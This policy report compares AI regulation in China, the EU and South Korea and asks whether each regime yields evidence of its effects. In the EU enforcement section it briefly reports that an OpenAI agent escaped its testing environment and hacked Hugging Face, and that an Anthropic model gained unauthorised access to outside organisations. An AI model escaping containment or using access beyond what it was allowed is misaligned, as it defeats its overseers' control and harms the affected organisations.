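| 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Systems that choose or rank what users see | Made filing compulsory |
| 2022 | Provisions on "deep synthesis" | AI-generated images, video and voices | Extended filing to these systems |
| 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Chatbots and similar services | Brought in large models, with a separate filing track |
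| 2025 | National standard on generative AI safety | Security throughout a model's life | Became the practical benchmark for large-model filings |

The recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, covered several public grievances. Sheehan and Du (2022) explain in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that platforms had to avoid endangering national security and provide an explanation when an algorithm harmed a user's legitimate interests. Other provisions dealt with monopolistic behaviour and the dispatching software that pushed delivery drivers into dangerous working conditions.

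The CAC revised its approach between measures. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) describe two tracks that now run side by side. The older one covers what a service does to its users. The newer one covers the large model behind a service and requires developers to submit material such as their data-labelling rules, test questions and a list of blocked keywords. The CAC also wrote separate self-assessment forms for seven types of algorithm, so the questions for a system that ranks products differ from those for one that generates text.

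New technologies and new worries prompted these changes. Pi and colleagues attribute the second track to the risks of large models themselves, including problems with their training data and the difficulty of controlling them. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, points to face-swapping apps, investigative journalism and ideas that companies promoted. These are reasonable grounds for a rule, but none is a measured result of the previous rule.

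The regulator did learn about the industry. Sheehan and Du write that officials had little idea at first what to ask. One report described staff of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, using metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems to the CAC. With a basic registry, officials could see what information they lacked and had a basis for asking for more. Sheehan and Du see a parallel with China's early internet controls, which outsiders often called futile until the government had gradually learned enough to tighten them. Issuing narrow rules in sequence, including generative AI measures labeled "interim", therefore made mistakes easier to correct, since the CAC could change its questions for the next technology without rewriting a comprehensive statute.

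Another country that copied the text of these rules would not get the same system, because filing a large model in China involves repeated consultations and tests with the CAC's local offices. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this procedure. Specialists disagree about whether filing is closer to registration or licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observation that many firms need only register their security assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who writes that regulators came to treat registration more like a licence. Pi and colleagues agree with Sheehan and describe filing as approval before market entry. Companies that do not file may be unable to launch, and some app stores now require a filing number for new apps.

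### What the registry publishes

The public sees very little of what companies file. Sheehan and Du examined the first 30 entries, which the CAC released in August 2022. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, the algorithm adds measures of searching, discussion and sharing and multiplies the total by an interaction rate, which anyone could have guessed. The user manual showed that the CAC privately collected far more, including the name and source of every training dataset, whether the system used biometric or other personal information, and a security self-assessment. Companies did not appear to hand over the code itself.

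The CAC still publishes only summary details, such as the algorithm's name, category, purpose and filing number. It releases them in batches of Word documents, which researchers must download and combine by hand. Pi and colleagues combined them and counted 5,822 algorithms filed by 3,787 organisations as of November 2025. About 67% were generative AI services and 20% were technical support for such services. Three-quarters of the organisations had filed only one algorithm.

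On the large-model track, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, and local offices had registered 435 applications built on models already filed, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert gives 72 services and 49 applications for March and April.

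These numbers show that companies file, and they give outsiders a useful overview of the industry, but they don't show that services have become safer. The growth comes partly from the boom in generative AI and partly from local subsidies, such as Shenzhen's payments of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Pi and colleagues do not assess whether the registry works. They argue that researchers must first decide which of its functions to judge, because it controls access to the market and gives the state information as well as serving as a public record. They also doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions.

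Britain's register discloses much more than China's, but the incentives to comply are much weaker. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, including how each tool works and its impact, in a searchable database. They face no penalty if they don't, and the database held only about 80 records by 2025.

### Plans for a national AI law

China had no single national AI statute in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the planning agency, said the government would systematically sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. The government also plans legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards for the whole life of a system. The justice minister had said in the spring that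 work on AI legislation would accelerate during the year. In Caixin's report, Wang gave no date for a draft.

On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (People's Daily, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

If the comprehensive law draws on the earlier measures, China will have regulated particular technologies for more than four years before writing general principles. The planning agency has not said what kind of experience it will consider. The CAC's private files could show which risks companies reported and how often officials returned filings, but finding out what happened to users would take separate research.

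### How the pilots and the AI rules meet the five conditions

Local pilots satisfy the first condition because the policies were actually in force, although officials put unusual effort into them. The documents and budgets are open enough for Wang and Yang to reconstruct who took part and what they spent. Officials record outcomes such as growth, and places outside a pilot provide a comparison, though the two groups are not evenly matched. Publication is the weakest point, because the central government promotes successful pilots as models and publicizes failures much less. A province or foreign government that studies Chinese pilots will therefore hear mostly about policies that seemed to work. Luo and colleagues found that even within China, cities whose leaders compete for promotion are less likely to learn from one another.

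The AI rules also meet the first condition, because the filing duty has applied to recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Outsiders can check whether a service has a filing number, but not whether its developer carried out the safety measures in its self-assessment. The public registry records no outcomes, such as user complaints or accidents involving delivery drivers, and the fifth condition depends on such results. Because the rules are national, no province without them can serve as a comparison, although a researcher could compare types of service that came under the rules at different times. Foreign legislators can therefore study how China built a filing system and how quickly it adapted the forms, but the CAC holds most of the evidence about what the filings achieved, if officials have gathered any.

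## The EU AI Act: amended before its main duties applied

China's regulator issued a series of narrow rules, while the European Union wrote a single law for almost every use of AI. The AI Act was to apply in stages between February 2025 and August 2027. In July 2026, a few days before the most demanding part was due to start, the EU postponed it until December 2027. By then, other governments had modelled laws on the Act, although no company had yet had to comply with its main duties.

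### Four groups of rules

The Act imposes stricter rules on riskier uses of AI and makes some uses illegal. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases from images scraped off the internet.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. Some, which lawyers call stand-alone systems, are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are high-risk because they are safety components in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices or lifts. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, use training data of adequate quality, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Before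 selling the system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements.

Transparency duties apply to AI that people might mistake for a person, or whose output they might mistake for the real thing. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and image generators must put machine-readable marks on their images.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The provider must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission unit that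 supervises these providers.

### A law drafted before ChatGPT

The Commission published a blueprint for AI regulation in February 2020. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission turned to binding rules because its expert group had found gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded obligations and some companies wanted legal certainty. It published a full draft in April 2021.

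Negotiations took more than two and a half years. European Sources Online, a documentation service, records that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. The European Parliament agreed its position in June 2023, and the two reached a deal that December.

The 2021 draft classified AI systems by their intended purpose. A model that can write poems, rank job applicants and answer medical questions has no single purpose, so it did not fit the scheme. Negotiators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models.

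The 2021 draft was premature only in part. Its list of high-risk uses has lasted well. A job applicant faces the same risk of an unfair rejection whether the employer ranks applicants with a language model or with older software. But the draft also assumed that the maker of every important AI system could say what the system was for, and that assumption failed within 20 months. The slow negotiations helped, because the EU would otherwise have had to amend the law almost at once.

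The negotiators wrote the model rules in about a year, and those rules may become outdated sooner. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of threshold. The Commission can change the threshold and the list of high-risk uses by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. It cannot change the prohibitions this way, and adding one requires full legislation, as the EU found in 2026.

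### What applies and when

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI part and sped up its passage so it would take effect before the August 2026 deadline. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

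| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight prohibitions; duty to train staff in AI | Training duty softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; Commission enforcement of the model rules | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibition on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | New |
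| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by generators on sale before August 2026 | Four months later |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state's regulatory sandbox | 12 months later |
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk duties | 16 months later |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products | 12 months later |

Some duties took effect even though the guidance on them came late. The Commission issued its transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties applied (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Older AI generators got four extra months to add the required marks to their output.

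### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The legislators gave three reasons in the regulation's preamble. The main one was that technical standards were late. The Act sets general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and European standards bodies turn them into specific procedures and tests. The law presumes that a provider following an official standard complies. Without a standard, each provider has to devise and defend its own tests. The law firm Cooley notes that companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

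The other two reasons, which were related, were that member states had been slow to set up the Act's supervisory authorities and the system for certifying products, and that keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly.

None of these reasons concerned what the duties had done to companies or to the people they protect, because the duties had not applied. The legislators had learned only how far preparations had got. Two other amendments came closer to observed effects:

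- The duty to train staff in AI had applied since February 2025. Companies originally had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, and now they must only take measures to support it. The preamble cites companies' experience and data on the burden for smaller firms, but nothing on whether employees had come to understand AI any better.
- The new prohibition responds to the spread of "nudification" apps. The legislators had good evidence of the harm, but this was evidence about the technology and not about the Act's effects.

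Other countries can still learn from the delay that duties that depend on technical standards should not start until the standards are written. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin once it confirmed that the supporting material was ready, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when the duties start. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have to decide in late 2027 whether to postpone the duties again.

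### Simplification or more time

The Commission presented its proposal as "targeted simplification measures to ensure timely, smooth, and proportionate implementation". One argument for it is that requirements protect few people if companies cannot tell how to comply and some countries have nobody to enforce them. The legislators also rejected some of the proposed loosening, keeping a registration duty that the Commission wanted to drop and restoring a strict test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

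The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. White & Case, which advises companies on the Act, also concludes that the extension does not materially reduce the work required.

That criticism fits stand-alone AI systems better than AI in products. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has gained 16 months and, if it is small enough, simpler paperwork, but it must still meet the central requirements. A maker of industrial machinery has gained more, because the EU moved most of the manufacturer's AI duties into machinery law. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which duties it will limit where product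 law already gives equivalent protection.

The two sides disagree about where the burden comes from. If it comes from missing standards, compliance should become cheaper once companies have them, and the delay will have been worthwhile. If it comes from the requirements themselves, companies will still find them too heavy in 2027. Settling this would require data on what companies spend to follow finished standards and some measure of the harm avoided. People who want stronger protection object that rejected job applicants and borrowers must wait 16 more months for the Act's safeguards, although discrimination and data protection law still covers them.

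The delay also widened an exemption. Under the European Union's regulation, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A program for ranking applicants first sold in June 2027 would have had to comply under the old dates. Now its seller can keep selling the same version to new customers after December 2027 with no high-risk duties, which gives it a reason to sell early and avoid redesigning the program. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

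### Where evidence could come from

Several parts of the Act could produce information about its effects, but most depend on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so they won't yield much before December 2027.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Under the amendments, some providers, chiefly those that build a system on their own general-purpose model, report instead to the AI Office, which passes the information on. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the changes that centralise enforcement. The reports would show authorities what kinds of failure occur, but not how often, unless somebody also recorded how widely companies used each system. A rising count might only mean that companies had become better at reporting.

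**The EU database.** Providers must register stand-alone high-risk systems in a database that will be largely public. Some providers will conclude that their system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must register too, but the amendments removed the summary of their reasons from the entry. Outsiders will therefore be able to count the companies that claim this exemption but not read their reasons, because only authorities can ask for the assessment. Like China's registry, the database records which systems exist but not how they affected people.

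**Monitoring after sale.** Providers must also track how their high-risk systems perform in use. This may be the richest source of evidence, because it covers ordinary use as well as accidents. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a common template for monitoring plans. Legislators dropped the mandatory template to give companies more flexibility, and the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by September 2027. If companies each measure performance in their own way, a regulator will struggle to compare two hiring tools or add up results across an industry.

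Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2027, and the AI Office may set up one for the whole EU. Sandboxes and stand-alone duties were originally to start on the same day. The new dates improve on this by giving authorities at least four months of sandbox experience before the stand-alone duties begin and a year before the product duties do.

### The AI Office begins to ask questions

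Evidence about general-purpose models could come much sooner. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now also demand access to models to evaluate them (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

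The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 providers received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned safety, while others concerned copyright and transparency and went particularly to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that supervision was very cooperative before the requests, but that the requests assumed providers had already prepared their documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

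Two events in the summer of 2026 prompted some of the safety questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026) cites a Euronews report that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough.

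It is uncertain whether the Act covers such cases. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asks whether its rules apply to a model that escapes from a test, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Legislators added rules for models in 2023 because the 2021 draft assumed that AI had fixed purposes. By 2026 the difficulty was a model that caused harm while its developer was still testing it. Even a finding that the Act does not apply would help other legislatures by showing them a gap to close in their own laws.

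The AI Office's capacity will limit what it finds out. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people worked in the Office's model evaluation unit when the powers took effect. The amended Act entitles the Office to adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. The Office can also draw on outsiders, and Mätzler notes that it has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

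### Evaluations that come too early

*Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to review the law. Once a year, the Commission must check whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. By 2 August 2028 it must report on transparency, supervision and whether to add new areas of high-risk use. It must evaluate the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029 and assess its enforcement by 2 August 2031.

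The 2026 regulation changed when the duties apply but left these dates unchanged. The table shows the maximum number of months of experience each report could draw on, with figures under the original schedule in brackets.

| Rules | Report of August 2028 | Report of August 2029 | Report of August 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 42 | 54 | 78 |
| General-purpose model duties | 36 | 48 | 72 |
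| The same, with enforcement | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Transparency duties | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Stand-alone high-risk duties | 8 (24) | 20 (36) | 44 (60) |
| High-risk duties for products | 0 (12) | 12 (24) | 36 (48) |

The product duties start on the day the first report is due. The Commission will have less data than the dates in the table would allow. If it stopped collecting data six months before each deadline, it would have two months of data on stand-alone systems for the 2028 report, 14 for the 2029 report and 38 for the 2031 report.

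The exemption for older systems reduces the evidence further. If providers replaced or significantly redesigned 30% of their stand-alone systems each year, the duties would cover about 21% of systems by August 2028, 45% by August 2029 and 73% by August 2031. Providers may change their systems faster, but the exemption gives them a reason to delay. The 2029 evaluation could easily find that the high-risk rules had made little difference simply because they did not yet apply to most systems.

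The early dates suit some of the Commission's tasks. By 2028 it can judge whether authorities have enough staff, and it may be able to identify a missing area of high-risk use without data on the areas already listed. Article 112 tells the Commission to pay particular attention in the 2028 report to authorities' resources, fines, standards and the number of companies entering the market, all of which concern administration or business activity. When the Commission proposes amendments, it must consider the effect of AI systems on health, safety and fundamental rights, but the clause does not require it to measure how far the Act changed those effects.

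### The high-risk rules as evidence

The high-risk rules cannot meet the first condition before December 2027. Some companies are preparing early, but they probably have the largest legal departments, so their experience will be a poor guide to that of other companies.

Once the duties apply, outsiders will be able to see whether a provider has registered its system, but they will find it harder to tell whether the provider has managed the risks well. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones may need an independent assessor. Providers of other stand-alone systems assess themselves.

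The Act does not require the employers and banks that use the systems to compile figures on outcomes such as wrongful rejections.

The rules will apply in every member state, so researchers will not be able to compare states with and without them. They could instead compare countries whose authorities start work at different times, or compare exempt systems with covered ones if they allowed for companies that had rushed products out to avoid the duties. Comparing results from before and after the rules apply would be simpler. The delay leaves a year to record how hiring and credit systems perform now, but the amending regulation does not require anyone to do so.

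Published results are unlikely before the August 2029 evaluation, more than eight years after the Commission proposed the law. Countries that legislate before then can learn from the Act's text and from the EU's trouble preparing for it, but not from its effects.

### The general-purpose model rules as evidence

By early December 2026, the Act's rules for AI models had already applied for 16 months, and the Commission had been able to enforce them for four. Anyone can check whether a provider has published a summary of its training data, but the safety documents go to the AI Office. The AI Office must publish its formal decisions about the AI systems it supervises, including any penalties, but it does not have to publish companies' answers to its questions.

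Because disasters are rare, serious incidents are the closest thing to a countable outcome. The events of summer 2026 show that such incidents occur and that a regulator may find companies' voluntary disclosures about them insufficient.

The Act is weakest on comparison. Companies usually sell the same model worldwide, so if a developer applies the EU's rules everywhere, as the Brussels effect would predict, there is no version of the model without those rules to compare against. Researchers could compare companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice with those that did not, but more careful companies may have been more likely to sign.

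Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office's performance by August 2028, after two years of enforcement, and to report to Parliament and the Council. Unlike the report on the 2029 general evaluation, this one is not explicitly required to be public, although reports to Parliament usually are.

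## South Korea and other countries that followed the European design

South Korea's National Assembly passed a comprehensive AI law on 26 December 2024, five weeks before the EU's first prohibitions took effect. Korean legislators could therefore study the European text but not its results. Korea's duties for sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, have applied since 22 January 2026, while the EU has postponed its equivalent duties until December 2027. Korea should therefore be one of the first places where the effects of this kind of law can be observed.

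### How EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad through companies or legislatures. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives the example of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law whose standards Apple and Google applied worldwide and which inspired privacy laws in California in 2018 and Brazil in 2020.

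Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast that parts of the AI Act would spread both through companies applying its rules outside the EU and through other countries adopting similar laws. They argued that other legislatures might copy the Act because governments may expect EU rules to be well made and to suit their own aims, or because the EU may promote its approach in international bodies or write it into trade terms. They added that a country whose companies already comply in order to sell in Europe can adopt similar rules at little extra cost.

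European lawmakers also cited the Brussels effect, the tendency of other countries to copy EU rules, as a reason to pass the Act quickly, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Lawmakers who hope other countries will copy their law have less reason to wait for evidence.

Companies can apply EU rules to their products everywhere or keep a second version outside Europe that ignores them. Applying the rules everywhere may mean removing features or hiring more staff, while a second version is especially expensive if engineers have to separate the two versions early in development. For example, a company that would spend €3 million a year to apply the rules everywhere will do so if a second version would cost €10 million a year, but will follow them only in Europe if a second version would cost €1 million. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected medical devices and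 some software for managing workers to follow EU rules worldwide, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

### Can companies split AI by market?

Europe's privacy law spread through companies because it made them rebuild the systems that store and process data, and keeping a weaker parallel system elsewhere would have saved them nothing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Christoph's argument that AI is different because a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the accompanying risk assessments and disclosures. European customers get the full set of documents and others get the minimum. Running both tiers is cheap because the model, the expensive part, already exists.

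Iradukunda argues the opposite about the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer that signed it could avoid them elsewhere only by building a different model for each market. The code would then become the worldwide minimum for its signatories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also suggests that the code's safety chapter may shape what people everywhere expect of the most advanced developers.

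Christoph allows an exception for the most advanced models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself, so the disagreement is mostly about less advanced AI. On that, Crum sides with Christoph. Customers can switch models more easily than they can leave a social network, and companies already adapt AI to the car or medical device that contains it, so they can also adapt it to a country. But some duties for high-risk systems go beyond paperwork, because the quality of training data and the accuracy of a system are part of the product. Siegmann and Anderljung expected accuracy and cybersecurity requirements to be among those that spread.

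There is little direct evidence so far. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected the privacy documents of 11 developers and found that some vary by region. OpenAI, for example, has a separate policy for Europe. This fits Christoph's view, but a privacy notice is much cheaper to vary than a safety test. A better test would compare what a hiring-software company gives its customers inside and outside the EU, but this can't be done until the high-risk duties apply.

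Another difficulty is that legislatures can easily copy the Act's general requirements but not the supporting technical standards, which the EU has not finished. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law built around softer technical standards, and concludes that it is not well designed for export.

### What South Korea borrowed and changed

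South Korea was the first jurisdiction outside the EU to enact a comprehensive AI law, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Its AI Basic Act merged 19 bills that members of the National Assembly had introduced since May 2024, as *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) notes. In *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, Yoo (2026) writes that the process was rushed and took place during a severe political deadlock, and that the EU's law was one inspiration for the Act.

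The main idea borrowed from the European design is to set stricter duties for a list of sensitive uses. Korea calls AI systems in these uses "high-impact", and its list includes healthcare, education, finance, employment and essential public services. Companies must manage the risks, be able to explain results, keep records and let people oversee the system. Korea also requires companies to disclose AI use to users and label AI output, and it uses computing power to identify the most capable models. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

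| | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine | None |
| Start of duties for sensitive uses | December 2027 for stand-alone systems | January 2026 |
| Most capable models | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations; the developer can contest this | Above 10²⁶ operations, and also state of the art and able to affect people's rights widely |
| Reports of serious incidents | Providers must file them | No reporting channel in the Act |
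| Maximum fine | €35 million or more | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would face the EU's strictest model rules but fall outside Korea's category. Korea does outlaw some harmful uses in other laws. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, cites a 2024 law against viewing sexually explicit deepfakes and a ban on election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote.

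Lee compares the Korean fine with the EU's €35 million, but the EU reserves that level for prohibited practices, a category the Korean law lacks. Crum puts the EU fine for other breaches at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, and €15 million is still more than 800 times the Korean maximum. Korean lawmakers say 80 to 90% of their Act promotes the industry, and the low fine and high computing threshold fit that aim. Concern about losing AI business probably shaped these changes, because nobody had results from the EU to justify them.

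### A grace period without inspections

The Act left much of the detail to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry missed its June 2025 target for a draft decree, published one on 8 September and revised it on 12 November. Lee reports that a start-up organisation surveyed 101 Korean AI companies that December and found that 98% did not feel ready. Start-ups have an interest in saying they are unprepared, but the decree was still unfinished a few weeks before the Act took effect.

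The ministry responded with a grace period of at least a year, during which it will not impose fines. The US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, adds that the ministry will also defer fact-finding investigations except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. If the ministry had suspended only the fines, its officials could have spent 2026 inspecting companies and recording who complied. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents on the 2025 draft that promised an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

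Lee gives the EU's delays as one reason for the grace period. Korea announced the length of the grace period a week before the European Commission formally proposed a postponement, so officials can only have been reacting to the EU's slow preparations and to talk of a pause. They seem to have learned from the EU how long a government needs to prepare.

### What the first year produced

The ministry opened a support desk for companies. According to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), it had received 461 online inquiries by September 2026. Of these, 212 concerned transparency duties and 117 concerned whether a system counted as high-impact, together 71% of the total.

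Many of the transparency questions concern watermarks. The Act does not distinguish between visible and invisible marks. Ministry guidelines allow both, but a company that uses an invisible mark, such as machine-readable data inside an image file, must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics say this removes much of the reason to use an invisible mark. The definition of a high-impact system is hard to apply because companies must judge in advance whether their system has a "serious effect." A law professor told 조 that legislators should set the criteria in binding law instead of leaving them to a ministry notice.

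*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 to amend the Act. Some would loosen the law, for instance by exempting simple photo editing from labels. Others would extend it to AI that assigns work to employees, or make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. In early August, seven were before a committee and two were open for public comment.

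In October a federation of large businesses asked the ministry for 19 changes. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) describes several of them. The federation wants to exempt tools that a company uses only internally from the duties, unless the tools are high-impact. It also wants developers to give safety information to the companies that build on their models, because under the Act they now need only make an effort to do so. In exchange, companies would no longer have to publish that information.

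| Unclear point | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Who must mark AI output? | Developers add a machine-readable mark and service companies a visible one |
| Does a tool for staff count as an AI service? | Only if it is high-impact |
| Is software that produces scores or probabilities "generative AI"? | Limit the term to systems meant to create text, images, video and similar content |
| Who answers for a general tool that another company turns into a high-impact service? | The company that changed its use |

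A bill introduced in July would split marking duties much as the EU does. Legislators elsewhere can ask all four questions before they copy either law.

Companies contact the desk because they bear the duties, though, so the record is biased toward their concerns. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected has no reason to call, and may not know that a system was involved. Lee reports that Korea's human rights commission expected loopholes in the decree, and that human rights lawyers see little protection for individuals against fraud or impersonation. A count of companies' questions will not reveal these problems.

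### Whether the Korean law made anyone safer

Korea's experience does not yet provide evidence on this question. The duties have applied since January 2026, but companies have had little reason to obey them. By late October, the ministry had still not adopted the two notices that explain how to carry out the safety duties, though it had published drafts in March and July. The same problem led the EU to postpone its high-risk rules, but Korea let the duties start and suspended their enforcement.

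Outsiders can check whether an image or chatbot carries a label but not whether a company manages its risks well, and officials are mostly not checking. The Act also has no channel for reporting incidents. Schwab and colleagues found only voluntary guidelines under which financial companies report incidents to their supervisor.

The grace period could still be useful for research. Researchers could sample Korean chatbots and online images now and repeat the sample after fines begin in 2027 or later, to test whether enforcement makes companies label more. Testing whether labels stop people from being deceived would require a separate measure, such as reports of fraud.

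### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including South Korea and the EU. They chose places that host no developer of the most advanced models but influence how people use and regulate them, such as Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They read the original laws, guidelines, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 and looked for provisions relevant to general-purpose AI on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. Language models helped extract provisions, and researchers checked each one against the source.

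Of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, only 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions. So governments address the same subjects, but mostly through advice, strategies and bills.

Outside Korea, governments that borrowed from the EU adopted its high-risk category but not its separate category for general-purpose models. They copied the part of the Act that dates from the 2021 draft and that the EU has not yet applied. Only the EU and Korea tie duties to the computing power used to train a model.

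Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed findings count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one that applies to developers. There is therefore at most one such duty outside the EU, and Korea is not yet enforcing its Act. No developer outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

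These figures describe texts, not behaviour, and the method favours the EU because the researchers drew their categories partly from its Act. A rule can also have more force than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Another expert said that commercial chatbots in Chile began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although companies had resisted at first. Few of the binding AI laws have yet been shown to change what companies do, though the Chilean example rests on one person's account.

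### Copies made before the original applied

Fewer countries have copied the EU's AI law than its privacy law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the exception, with two laws that resemble the EU's, and says Brazil and Canada were drafting similar ones. Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which are not among the twenty jurisdictions, passed general AI laws in late 2025 that also sort systems by risk.

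| Text | Date | EU duties in application at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, bill | 2023 | None | Not passed |
| Chile, bill | May 2024 | None | Not passed |
| South Korea, law | December 2024 | None | In force since January 2026 |
| Nigeria, bill | November 2025 | Prohibitions; model duties, not yet enforceable | Not passed |
| Kazakhstan, law | November 2025 | The same | In force since January 2026 |
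| Vietnam, law | December 2025 | The same | In force since March 2026 |
| Kenya, bill | February 2026 | The same | Not passed |

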